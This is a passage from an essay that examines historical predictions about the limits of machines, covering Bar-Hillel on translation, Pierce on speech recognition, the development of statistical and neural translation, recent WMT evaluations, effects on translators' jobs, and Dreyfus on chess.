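He gave two main reasons. One was that existing learning machines learned very little. Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved with practice, but Samuel had given it the rules of the game and a good set of strategies, and it learned only how to rank the strategies. Nobody had shown how a computer could discover the rules of a grammar by going through large amounts of text. People who said that it would do so by "induction" were using a "magic word". This was a fair description of the field in 1962.

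Bar-Hillel's other reason was that children master most of their language's grammar by the age of four or five, after hearing and speaking at most a few hundred thousand utterances. He concluded that they must be born with a special faculty for language, the result of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. He said people should forget about teaching computers to construct grammars until somebody could build a computer whose initial state resembled a newborn child's. He may well have been right about children, but the argument shows only that a machine without the inborn faculty could not learn from as little language as a child hears, and today's large language models learn from trillions of words.

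In the lecture, he also described a possibility he had once taken seriously, that writers might unintentionally leave enough formal clues in their texts for a program to produce translations "without understanding" that nobody could tell from a human translator's. He dismissed this on the evidence of ten years' work: "it just didn't turn out this way". In one place he limited his claim about learning machines to learning abilities "as we know them today or foresee them according to known principles", which makes it a claim that no known method would work. The conclusion, where he used the word "still-born", has no such limit.

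In *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation* (1971), Bar-Hillel admitted that he had used "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense". A translation that is useless to one reader can be good enough for another, or for the same reader if he can ask the computer questions about it. But he wrote that the ideal of matching a good human translator on texts in general had led to "a dead end". For high quality, the machine would have to understand the text "in an appropriate sense", including who wrote it, for whom, and what the writer expected the readers to know already. No adequate theory of these things existed, and he saw little chance of one soon. As in 1960, he assumed that people would need the theory before a machine could have the ability.

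For a long time events seemed to confirm Bar-Hillel's view. At a symposium in 1995 Macklovitch judged that Bar-Hillel had been almost entirely right, since machines did at most 5 per cent of the world's translation. He mentioned the new statistical systems but thought the field was still stuck where it had been in the early 1960s. At the same meeting Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, accepted that a complete database of world knowledge was unattainable, though his own group was writing partial ones. He expected statistical methods to run short of translated texts to learn from, and to fail in the end because language is open-ended. But he was less sure of this than Bar-Hillel had been. The best chess programs contained little knowledge of strategy and still beat those that contained more, and he conceded that rule-based translation might likewise lose to systems with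 less knowledge.

### Pierce on speech recognition

John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, made much the same argument about speech recognition in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a 1969 letter in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He argued that people follow speech by having a general sense of what a conversation is about and guessing much of the rest, rather than by recognising each sound or word. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, recounts one of Pierce's examples, in which native speakers of English can follow a conversation on a noisy train but a foreigner with fluent English cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine for typing out general speech was "simply impossible" unless it had an intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's.

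The machines of the time were very limited. In 1952 Bell Laboratories built one that recognised spoken digits from a single speaker with 97 per cent accuracy. IEEE's *Speech Recognition* (2021) notes that, at this rate, it got a seven-digit telephone number right only about 80 per cent of the time (0.97⁷ ≈ 0.81). In March 1967 Science News described a promising new IBM device that recognised the words "one" to "nine". Pierce thought that general-purpose recognition was far away and that special-purpose recognition had little economic use. According to Furui, his judgement stopped the research at Bell Laboratories, which resumed some years later when a researcher arrived on secondment from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

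In 1971 the US Defense Department began a $15 million programme to recognise 90 per cent of spoken sentences drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Three of the systems relied on rules that experts had written, and in 1976 they reached 24, 44 and 74 per cent. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, reached 95 per cent, though it took eighty times as long as the speech itself. It matched the sound against 98 stored templates and considered only the sentences that its small grammar allowed.

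Later systems kept the idea of narrowing down what the speaker could have said, but replaced the fixed grammar with statistics. If f is the recorded sound and e a possible sequence of words, the program looks for the e that makes

p(e) × p(f | e)

as large as possible. The second factor is the probability of the sound given the words, which the program learns from recordings. The first is the probability that anyone would say those words at all. One can estimate it by counting, in a large body of text, how often each word follows the two before it. Take the sentence "My dog ate your sausage". "Ate" and "eight" sound the same, so the recording cannot decide between them. But "dog ate your" is far commoner than "dog eight your", so the program writes "ate".

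Pierce was right that listeners depend on expectation. He quoted the psychologist William James, who had observed in the nineteenth century that memory supplies much of what we think we hear. But Pierce wrongly supposed that only an intelligence like a person's could supply the expectations. Counts of three-word sequences contain no knowledge of the world, yet they predicted words well enough to make dictation possible. *A Perspective on Speech Recognition* (1990), from Bell Laboratories itself, reported that machines could recognise several thousand separately spoken words from a speaker they had been trained on, although human performance was still out of reach. In 1997 Dragon sold a program for $695 that had a vocabulary of 23,000 words and took dictation at 100 words a minute, after 45 minutes of training on the user's voice.

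Levinson (1995), in *Speech recognition technology*, argued that small improvements would never close the gap to human performance and that the field needed a revolution in its thinking. He had a point, since much of the later progress came from replacing the older statistical models with neural networks. In 2016 researchers at Microsoft reported that their system got about 6 per cent of words wrong on recorded telephone conversations, roughly the same as professional transcribers. A team at IBM then found that careful transcribers got about 5 per cent wrong, so the claim of equality was perhaps a little early. In 2021 voice assistants still had trouble with Caribbean and Cockney accents. Even so, these systems transcribed general conversation without anything like a native speaker's intelligence, which Pierce had called impossible. His more modest remark that general-purpose recognition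 seemed far away was correct.

### How a machine can learn what fits in a pen

Counting three-word sequences will not show which meaning "pen" has in Bar-Hillel's sentence, because "in the pen" fits both. Longer sequences hardly help, because a program that only counts has no data on a new sequence, and perhaps nobody had written "the box was in the pen" before 1960.

Neural language models avoid this difficulty by representing each word as a long list of numbers. The network takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, including these lists, to raise the probability it assigns to the word that actually comes next. The lists start out random, but people write about filling boxes, crates and baskets, carrying them and putting them in cars, so training makes the lists for those three words similar.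 Training on a sentence about a crate then also affects what the network predicts about boxes.

The network starts with one list of numbers for "pen", which covers both its meanings. Each time the word occurs, the network revises the list by mixing in information from other words in the passage, and learned parameters determine how much each word counts. The revised list comes to resemble the one for "pencil" in a sentence about signing a letter and the one for "cage" in a sentence about sleeping puppies. Word order also affects the result, so "inkstand" can shift "pen" towards the writing tool when the pen is in the inkstand, and towards the enclosure when the inkstand is in the pen.

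Some invented numbers show why this should favour the playpen. Suppose that 90 per cent of the pens in the training text are for writing and 10 per cent are enclosures. Suppose also that a box or something similar is inside the pen in one of every 10 million mentions of writing pens, but in one of every 100,000 mentions of enclosures. The odds that the pen containing Little John's box is an enclosure are then

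(0.10 × 1/100,000) ÷ (0.90 × 1/10,000,000) ≈ 11

to 1, even though writing pens are nine times as common. If a little boy and his toys are also five times as likely to turn up near an enclosure as near a writing pen, the odds rise to about 55 to 1. The network does not work through this sum. But parameters that give similar results also make better predictions, because a story about a playpen is more likely to continue with toys than with ink, and so training tends to produce them.

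The network can learn that boxes are bigger than fountain pens without being told, because that information is implicit in what people write about putting one thing into another. It also doesn't need an endless list of facts about chairs. It has a finite number of parameters and computes an answer when a sentence requires one, much as Bar-Hillel thought people do.

The method took a long time to work well on such sentences. In *The Box is in the Pen* (2020), Jie He and colleagues tested neural translation systems on 1,200 examples in which the right English for a Chinese sentence depended on common sense. Each example paired a correct translation with a wrong one. The systems scored the correct one higher at most about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. Sixty years after Bar-Hillel's demonstration, programs built specifically for translation still did badly at the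 task he had said they could not do.

General-purpose language models, which learn from far more text, do much better. The leading ones now normally translate "pen" as a playpen in the passage about Little John. This is weak evidence, though, because people have discussed the passage for more than sixty years, and the models' training text probably includes Bar-Hillel's own explanation of it.

### Pronouns and tables

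Sentences that nobody has discussed make a better test. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a collection of pronoun puzzles named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published an early example. In one puzzle, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. As with the box and the pen, the reader has to know something about sizes and containers. Since the two versions differ by one word, a program that relies only on which nouns usually occur together should do no better than guessing.

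In a 1984 article that Macklovitch quotes, Winograd wrote that programs close to full human understanding of language were impossible at present, "and conceivably forever". In 2016, the best program at the only competition for the pronoun puzzles got 58 per cent right. In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi and colleagues reported a language model that got 90 per cent of the original puzzles right after training on similar ones.

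"WinoGrande: An Adversarial Winograd Schema Challenge at Scale" (2019) suggested that some of the original Winograd puzzles, which ask what a pronoun refers to, might be easier than they looked. In a sentence about lions eating zebras because "they" are predators, a program can pick the lions just because "predator" often occurs near "lion". The paper introduced about 44,000 new puzzles and a method for filtering out those that such associations gave away. People got 94 per cent of the new puzzles right, while the best programs of 2019 got at most 79 per cent. In 2023 OpenAI reported 87.5 per cent for its model GPT-4. Associations explain part of the earlier programs' success on the original puzzles, but it is hard to see how they could explain most of GPT-4's success on the new ones.

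Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, made a related argument in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. Unlike Bar-Hillel, who had thought that nobody could supply the knowledge, LeCun knew that machines could learn from text but denied that text contained this knowledge.

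By 2023 people had put LeCun's example to the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answered that the object would move with the table. Although few people have probably written down the general fact, many have written about somebody who bumps into a table and spills the coffee, or wheels in a trolley of tea things. A model that predicts such passages well needs parameters that reflect what happens to things on a moving surface. His wider view, that text is a poor source for learning how the physical world behaves, does not depend on this example. A model that answers the question correctly can still be of little use for controlling a robot that has to clear a table.

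### Whether the prediction depended on understanding

One reply is that right answers do not prove understanding. Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped to devise the pronoun puzzles, took this position with Kocijan and colleagues in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023). They accepted that programs had beaten the test but denied that this showed the common sense it was supposed to measure. They may be right, because a program can score well on one set of sentences using methods that fail on slightly different ones.

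Bar-Hillel's prediction, however, was about the quality of translations. He expected them to be bad because machines lacked understanding, and in his 1962 lecture he considered the possibility of good translations produced without it. He thought this would not happen, but he did not suggest that such translations would not count. If a machine regularly matches the average qualified translator, his prediction is wrong whether or not the machine understands anything. Whether machines understand matters more for Pierce's claim, because he made a native speaker's intelligence a condition of success. But hardly anyone would say that the dictation programs of the 1990s or the telephone transcription systems of 2016 had that kind of intelligence.

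The objection does bear on the prediction if a lack of understanding leads to mistakes. Bar-Hillel noted that "pen" means a playpen only under ordinary circumstances, since the story might be a fairy tale or a dream. A system that has learned what people usually write is most likely to make mistakes where a text describes something unusual, and those mistakes will read as smoothly as the rest. Bar-Hillel warned in 1960 that readers would not notice such mistakes. Finding out how often they occur, compared with a qualified translator's, requires checking translations.

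## How machine translation came to work, and what it still cannot do

In the two decades after 1966, machine translation became more widely used, but its output remained far worse than a qualified translator's. Its suppliers succeeded mostly by finding texts that were easy to translate and readers who tolerated clumsy output. Better methods came later, from people who had stopped writing translation rules.

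### Useful output for limited needs

In 1970 the US Air Force replaced the system that ALPAC had examined with Systran, whose developer, Peter Toma, had done much of the programming for the Georgetown project. The European Commission bought an English-French version in 1976. Like its predecessors, Systran relied on large dictionaries and hand-written rules. Hutchins relates that Xerox, one of Systran's most successful users, controlled the vocabulary and sentence structures of its technical manuals, and Systran could then translate them into French, German and several other languages with almost no post-editing.

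The University of Montreal developed Météo, which began translating weather forecasts from English into French in 1976. Forecasts use few words and few kinds of sentence, and most of the words have only one meaning in that setting. A "front" in a forecast is a boundary between masses of air, never the front of a house or a line of battle, so the system didn't need any information about houses or battles.

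The Montreal group then tried to do the same for aircraft maintenance manuals and failed, largely because of long compound nouns. In a phrase like "main tank fuel pump", English does not show whether "main" describes the tank or the pump. A French translator usually has to decide, which is easy for someone who knows the aircraft. The project ended in 1981. A much larger European project, Eurotra, set out to translate between all the languages of the European Community, with no store of knowledge about the world and no human help during translation. By the end of the 1980s, no working system was in prospect. Much as Bar-Hillel had expected, rule-based translation needed an editor except where somebody had removed the need for general knowledge.

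### Translation by counting

In the late 1980s a group at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, applied to translation the statistical method that had worked for speech recognition. Their system, Candide, contained no rules of grammar. To translate a French sentence f, it looked for the English sentence e that was most probable given f. By Bayes' theorem,

P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) ÷ P(f)

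and since P(f) is the same for every candidate, the program can ignore it and choose the e that maximises

P(e) × P(f | e)

The formula is the one used in speech recognition, with a French sentence in place of the recorded sound. P(e) is again the probability of the English sentence, and P(f | e) is now the probability that a translator would translate it into that French sentence.

The word *avocat* in the French sentence *L'avocat a perdu le procès* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". Three candidate translations might compare as follows, using invented probabilities.

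| Candidate e | P(e) | P(f \| e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer lost the case | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| The avocado lost the case | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.003 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Lawyer the lost case the | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻²³ |

The avocado version has the highest P(f | e), because French has several words for lawyers but hardly any alternative to *avocat* for the fruit. But English writers almost never mention avocados losing cases, so the lawyer version scores more than 60,000 times higher overall. The scrambled version has the same P(f | e) as the correct one, since IBM's simplest model ignored word order, but it scores lower overall because nobody writes English like that. Separating the two probabilities made the method practical, because the translation probabilities could be crude as long as P(e) was good, and estimating P(e) required only English text, which was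 plentiful.

To estimate P(f | e), IBM used the debates of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. The program could match up the sentences, but nobody had marked which word corresponded to which. Suppose the program has only two pairs, "the house" with *la maison* and "the flower" with *la fleur*. It starts by giving "the" a probability of 1/3 of becoming each of the three French words. It then splits the credit for each French word equally between the two English words in the same pair. "The" gets credit for *la* twice but for *maison* and *fleur* only once each, so its probability of becoming *la* rises to 1/2 and the other two fall to 1/4. In the next round, "house" has a probability of 1/2 of becoming *maison* and "the" has only 1/4, so "house" gets two thirds of the credit for *maison*. "Flower" gets the same share for *fleur*. The probability that "the" becomes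 *la* therefore rises to 0.6, and it approaches 1 after many rounds.

Bar-Hillel complained in 1962 that people who expected machines to learn language by "induction" were using a magic word. IBM's procedure was a form of induction that anybody could program. It learned how words in two languages correspond rather than the rules of a grammar. This showed that a translation program could do without those rules, though it did not refute what he had said about grammar.

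In 1988 the group submitted a paper on its statistical approach to COLING, the main international conference on computational linguistics. An anonymous reviewer replied that Weaver had recognised the validity of such an approach in 1949, but that by 1950 everyone had recognised it as mistaken. The reviewer added that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that the paper was beyond the scope of the conference. The organisers accepted it anyway, and Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who had co-written it, showed the review to an audience in 2013. The reviewer was wrong about the history. In 1951 Bar-Hillel still thought statistics impractical because there were too many word combinations to count, but he didn't think the approach mistaken. Nobody had tried the method on a large scale and seen it fail.

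In early results, almost half of Candide's translations matched the parliamentary version, expressed the same sense in other words or were otherwise legitimate, which surprised most researchers, according to Hutchins. The rest were wrong or ungrammatical. In US government tests in 1992 and 1993, Candide's English was more fluent than Systran's but less faithful to the French.

Over the next decade researchers moved from translating single words to translating short sequences of words, which they called phrases. A program that translates *pomme de terre* word by word gets "apple of earth", but one whose examples include the whole phrase gets "potato". Koehn, Och and Marcu found in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (2003) that phrases of up to three words gave most of the benefit. Google began to offer a phrase-based system in 2006 and dropped Systran the following year. By then Google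 could estimate P(e) from about two trillion words, so the numbers that had discouraged Bar-Hillel in 1951 were no longer an obstacle.

The new method also removed much of the need for expertise in each language. Hutchins (2014) notes in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* that researchers using statistical methods do not have to know the languages involved, at least not in depth. Someone with enough translated Arabic could build an Arabic system without writing an Arabic grammar. But the programs still chose among short pieces, and they often failed when one part of a sentence depended on a distant part, as a German verb at the end of a clause may depend on its subject at the beginning.

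### From neural networks to language models

Neural translation does away with the separate pieces. In 2014 Sutskever, Vinyals and Le published *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, which describes one network that converts a whole sentence into a list of numbers and another that produces the translation from that list, one word at a time. Instead of using the IBM formula, the system estimates the probability of the translation directly, as

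P(e | f) = P(e₁ | f) × P(e₂ | e₁, f) × P(e₃ | e₁, e₂, f) × …

where e₁ is the first word of the translation, e₂ the second, and so on. Each new word can depend on the entire original sentence and on everything that the program has produced so far, so agreement over a long distance is no longer a special problem.

Long sentences were hard to fit into one list of numbers of fixed length, so Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, also in 2014, kept a separate list for each word of the original. Before producing each word of the translation, their network computes weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average those lists. When it produces "house", most of the weight may fall on the list for *maison*.

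Google moved its translation service to a neural system in late 2016. Its researchers asked bilingual raters to score translations of single sentences from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, the old phrase-based system scored 4.89, the neural system 5.43 and human translators 5.50. From Chinese to English, the scores were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64. By these ratings, the neural system's gain over the old one was larger than its remaining gap with human translators.

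The training material changed again with large language models, which learn mainly from ordinary text in many languages. Only a small part of that text is translations, yet a user can simply ask the models to translate. They can also take in a whole article at once, so they can use a name in one paragraph to translate a pronoun in another. General-purpose models now compete with programs built only for translation, and most teams that enter translation competitions start from a language model and train it further.

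### The claim of human parity

In March 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their neural system had reached parity with human translators. They defined parity as no significant difference between the scores bilingual judges gave to the machine's translations and to the human ones. The judges scored a standard set of news sentences one at a time.

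Almost any two translators will appear equal if the test is too easy or the judges are too careless to notice differences. Two groups soon repeated the comparison under stricter conditions.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's machine translations with human ones. The translators had no significant preference when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, but when they judged whole articles, they preferred the human version in 52 per cent of cases and the machine's in 37. They found the human versions more fluent in both sentences and articles. Much of the difference came from problems that don't show in a single sentence. In one article, for example, the machine used several different English names for the same phone service.

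*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way, 2018) examined the test. Half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English articles. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and the machine was translating these sentences back into English. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators also saw a larger gap between the human and machine translations than judges without translation training did.

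Microsoft's claim therefore held for a particular test but not for translating Chinese news in general. The gap between machine and human translation was already small, however. *Transforming machine translation* (Popel and colleagues, 2020) describes an English-Czech system from a 2018 competition. Judges who saw the news sentences in context rated it above a professional agency at preserving the meaning, though they found the agency's Czech more fluent.

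### The evaluations of 2025 and 2026

The field's main competition takes place at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which began as a workshop in 2006. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids several of the faults of 2018. All the texts were originally in the source language. Annotators saw passages of about a hundred words in the context of a longer document. For three of the subject areas, the organisers used a program to pick the documents most likely to be difficult to translate. In most language pairs, the annotators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100.

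The test covered 16 language pairs, 15 of which included a professional human translation. At least one machine system ranked above the human translation in nine pairs, and two systems tied with it in English to Korean. The human translation ranked first in the other five: English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and Japanese to Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 pairs. The table gives some of the average scores, which are comparable only within a row because each pair had its own annotators.

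| Language pair | Best machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Some of these results are less reliable than others. One annotator did all the work for Czech to German. For English to Chinese, annotators who scored the same passages agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement). The English to Ukrainian annotators spent about 0.3 seconds on each word of the original. Reading the original and its translation once at 250 words a minute takes about half a second per word, so they can hardly have checked carefully.

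One of the researchers, who had experience as a translator, rechecked 40 of the Serbian documents. The official annotators had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors. In the new count, Gemini still did clearly better than the human translation, although the human translation had slightly more unusually idiomatic passages. This more careful reading supports the main result, but it was the work of one person in one language.

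The human translators were professionals, but Kocmi and colleagues warn that the translations received less revision than a sworn translation or a published book would. A good translator with a good editor might well have beaten Gemini in more languages. But Bar-Hillel's standard was the average qualified translator, mistakes included, and a professional working to an ordinary budget is a fair example.

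How well machines translate into a language depends on more than its size. Bhojpuri has tens of millions of speakers in India and Nepal but little text online, yet Gemini scored 94.9 and the human translation 92.6. Machine translations into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, were "largely unusable", and systems often produced Swahili instead. But the human translation into Maasai scored no better, and the annotators hardly agreed with one another, so those scores are weak evidence of how machines compare with people. For Egyptian Arabic, systems usually failed by writing the standard Arabic of books and newspapers rather than the language Egyptians speak. The Icelandic result is the clearest evidence that machines still trail human translators, because experienced translators did the scoring, agreed fairly well and rated the human version ten points higher.

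### Literature and awkward sentences

In the 2025 test, literary passages got the highest scores of all, although literary translators have long thought their work the safest from machines. The best system averaged over 98 for translations into Chinese, Japanese and Serbian. The English text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan fiction site, and the organisers had too few stories to select hard passages as they did for news. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that annotators who look for errors may give a high score to a translation that has no mistakes but loses the author's voice.

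Zhang, Zhao and Eger tested that suspicion in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2025). When students marked errors in literary translations, the published human version beat the best language models in only about 42 per cent of cases. When students instead picked the best and worst of several versions, the human one won in about 82 per cent of cases, and professional translators gave it the higher overall score in about 94 per cent. Error counts therefore seem to be a poor measure of literary quality, and by better measures machines were still well behind professional translators.

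Machines also still mistranslate some ordinary sentences. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 texts, images and recordings in 109 languages that leading systems translate badly. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse is feminine and also means "sister". The nurses hold a men's record, so they are men, and a human translator chose a word that fits. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word.

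The example resembles Bar-Hillel's, since the right choice depends on a fact about athletics that the grammar does not supply. But contributors had to find examples on which at least eight out of ten machine translations failed, and Zouhar and colleagues say that their collection does not measure the quality an ordinary user gets. It shows that such failures exist in 2026 but not how common they are, and Bar-Hillel's pen example had the same limitation.

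The official results for 2026 are not yet out, as WMT (2026) has set its next conference for 28 and 29 October, but there is some early evidence. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), which uses part of the 2024 test, reports that machine systems now beat the human translation on accuracy, though it finds that different methods of evaluation rank the systems differently. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, had a language model score the entries for this year's conference. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked best by far, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people had done from scratch averaged 13.3, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.5. Perhaps the corrected translations were more polished, or perhaps a language model gives higher scores to text that keeps close to the structure of the original,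 as corrected machine output usually does. Kim, Park and Kim leave that question to the human judges.

That comparison may become harder to make, because for 2026 WMT encouraged its human translators to start from machine output and planned to have no human translation for many language pairs.

### What has happened to translators

Frey and Llanos-Paredes, in *Lost in Translation* (2025), compared 695 local labour markets in the United States with different levels of Google Translate use. For each additional percentage point of use, translator employment grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that without machine translation the country would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. These are jobs that were never created rather than dismissals, and the estimate assumes that the areas would otherwise have developed alike. Nearly all of the period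 was before ChatGPT's release.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of interpreters and translators to grow by 20 per cent in the ten years from 2021, but it expects growth of only 2 per cent in the ten years from 2024. It put their median pay at $59,440 a year in May 2024. This pay figure is a poor guide to the effect of machines because it combines translators with interpreters, who work with speech and often in person. It also excludes the self-employed, who include many translators and would probably feel a fall in demand first.

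When the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in January 2024, 36 per cent of the translators who replied said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43 per cent said it had reduced their income. Members who had lost work may have been more likely to answer. Many freelancers who still have work spend much of their time post-editing machine translations, and agencies usually pay less per word for this than for translation.

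This does not show that machines translate as well as the people who lost work. In ALPAC's cost formula, the disadvantage of raw machine output was the extra time each reader needed. If the output reads as smoothly as a human translation, readers need no extra time, and only the difference in price remains. Google charges $20 per million characters, or about 12 cents per thousand English words. The government agencies that ALPAC studied paid between $9 and $66 per thousand words for human translation, in 1960s dollars.

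### Which predictions were wrong, and when

Bar-Hillel and ALPAC made several separate predictions about translation, and they did not all fare alike.

| Claim | Success standard | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no "imaginable program" could find the meaning of "pen" | One word right in its context | Ever | Wrong by the early 2020s |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: high quality is "out of the question" | Average qualified translator, no editing | Foreseeable future | Right |
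| Bar-Hillel, 1960: high quality is unattainable "altogether" | The same | Ever | Wrong for several language pairs by 2025 |
| Bar-Hillel, 1962: machines "will never approach" qualified translators | Close to a qualified translator | No end date | Wrong for some major languages by 2016 to 2018 |
| Bar-Hillel, 1962: machine translation costs more once readers' time counts | Lower total cost | None stated | Wrong for ordinary texts once raw output read smoothly |
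| ALPAC, 1966: no "predictable prospect" | Useful text without editing | Foreseeable future | Right for general texts |

The date for "altogether" is the most open to dispute. The Czech news system is a case for 2018, but its Czech was less fluent than the agency's, and fluency is part of quality. The 2025 results are stronger evidence because they cover many languages and several kinds of text. None of the 16 language pairs was into English, however, so the results do not cover the translation of Russian science into English, which Bar-Hillel mostly had in mind. Machines are unlikely to do worse at that, since they have far more English to learn from than Serbian or Ukrainian.

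Bar-Hillel's "never approach" prediction failed earlier because "approach" is a lower standard than "match". In Google's 2016 test, the machine scored within a tenth of a point of the human translators from English to Spanish. Bar-Hillel did make an exception for "a radical change in the whole approach", and the move from written rules to learning was certainly radical. If the exception applies to the "never", that prediction was not wrong. His general position still was, because in the same year he considered translation by learning and called it still-born.

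Whether ALPAC's claim was right depends on what counts as useful. The scientists at Oak Ridge were already satisfied with unedited output when the report appeared, so the claim was wrong by their standard. By the committee's stricter standard, it held for a long time. Météo met that standard after ten years, but only for weather forecasts. Large numbers of people began to use unedited translations of general text in the late 1990s, when free services such as Babelfish appeared on the web, and even then they only wanted the gist. Most people would not call something thirty years away foreseeable. R. Ross Macdonald of Georgetown had promised freely usable translation within four or five years, a much less accurate prediction than the committee's.

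For some languages and texts, machines still fall short of the standard that Bar-Hillel set. In the 2025 results, an average qualified translator was still better than any machine at translating English into Icelandic. Professional literary translators also still do better than machines, as judged by their peers. Bar-Hillel observed that a few difficult sentences would always get through, and so far he has been right, as the example of the nurses shows. Such sentences alone do not make a machine worse than the average translator, however.

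## The argument from too many possibilities: chess and Go

A machine needs no knowledge of the outside world to play chess or Go, since the rules fit on a page and both players can see the whole board. Experts who doubted that machines would play these games well therefore had a different argument from Bar-Hillel's. They argued that the possible continuations multiply too fast for any computer to go through them all. Skilled people manage because they see which few moves matter. The doubters thought machines could not do this and so would not reach expert level.

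### How fast the possibilities grow

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a Go player about 250. If we count each player's move separately, looking n moves ahead means considering about 35ⁿ sequences in chess and 250ⁿ in Go.

| Moves ahead | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 62,500 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 3.9 billion |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 240 trillion |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 15 million trillion |

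*Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Future of Life Institute, 2016) gives the number of possible move sequences in a whole game as 35⁸⁰ for chess and 250¹⁵⁰ for Go, or roughly 10¹²³ and 10³⁶⁰. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that chess has at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, and that a machine checking a million a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to check them all.

The argument is right that nobody will ever play either game by working through every continuation. But a player can win without seeing the end of the game by judging positions better than the opponent. The argument therefore depends on its assumptions about how people judge positions and what machines can do instead.

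### What Dreyfus predicted

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that a good chess player thinks in two ways. Before "counting out", or going through moves and replies one at a time, the player has "zeroed in" on a part of the board that looks worth examining.

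Dreyfus's evidence was a transcript of a player thinking aloud, who began by noticing that his opponent had left a rook undefended. Dreyfus thought the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders, because the best evidence indicated that people consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move. He also rejected the idea that the player had checked them unconsciously, because he saw no clear reason for the player to switch from a fast, accurate unconscious search to a slow conscious one when he reached the rook. Dreyfus concluded that cues from all over the board had drawn the player's attention to the rook without his examining them one by one.

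A program without this ability had to use heuristics, rules of thumb for discarding most of the moves. Dreyfus objected that all the heuristics of the time either discarded some good moves or left too many to search. He also thought any attempt to improve a program's judgement of positions would be circular. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, and whether a capture exposes the king, and some of these depend on which pieces are in danger.

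The chess programs of the time were as bad as Dreyfus said. In 1957 Herbert Simon had forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but in 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He mentioned that in 1960 a ten-year-old beginner had beaten a program written by Simon and two colleagues. Martin and Williams (2025) checked the record in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* and found that journalists later turned this into a prediction that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. They also confirmed that Dreyfus himself lost to MIT's program MacHack in 1967.

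His actual predictions are harder to determine. He wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". On the next page he called this "only a practical objection" for chess, because a machine could in principle calculate the whole game. But a few pages later he wrote that the circle in judging positions would make the limits of a heuristic chess program "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". He classed chess and Go as "uncomputable games". His summary said that significant progress with activities of that class "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only known example was the human brain.

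In May 1997, the day after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Dreyfus appeared on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. He said that "everybody knew that eventually computers would win at chess", because chess is a closed world that has nothing to do with the rest of human life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accused him of changing his mind. Dreyfus replied that he had said from the beginning that computers could "in principle" play world-champion chess.

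The 1965 paper did not claim that machines could never play chess well, and Martin and Williams agree with Dreyfus about this. But the defence is limited, because a method that takes 10⁹⁰ years is possible only in principle. Dreyfus had also said that significant progress in practice would need something other than a digital computer. Deep Blue was a digital computer, so he was wrong about that.

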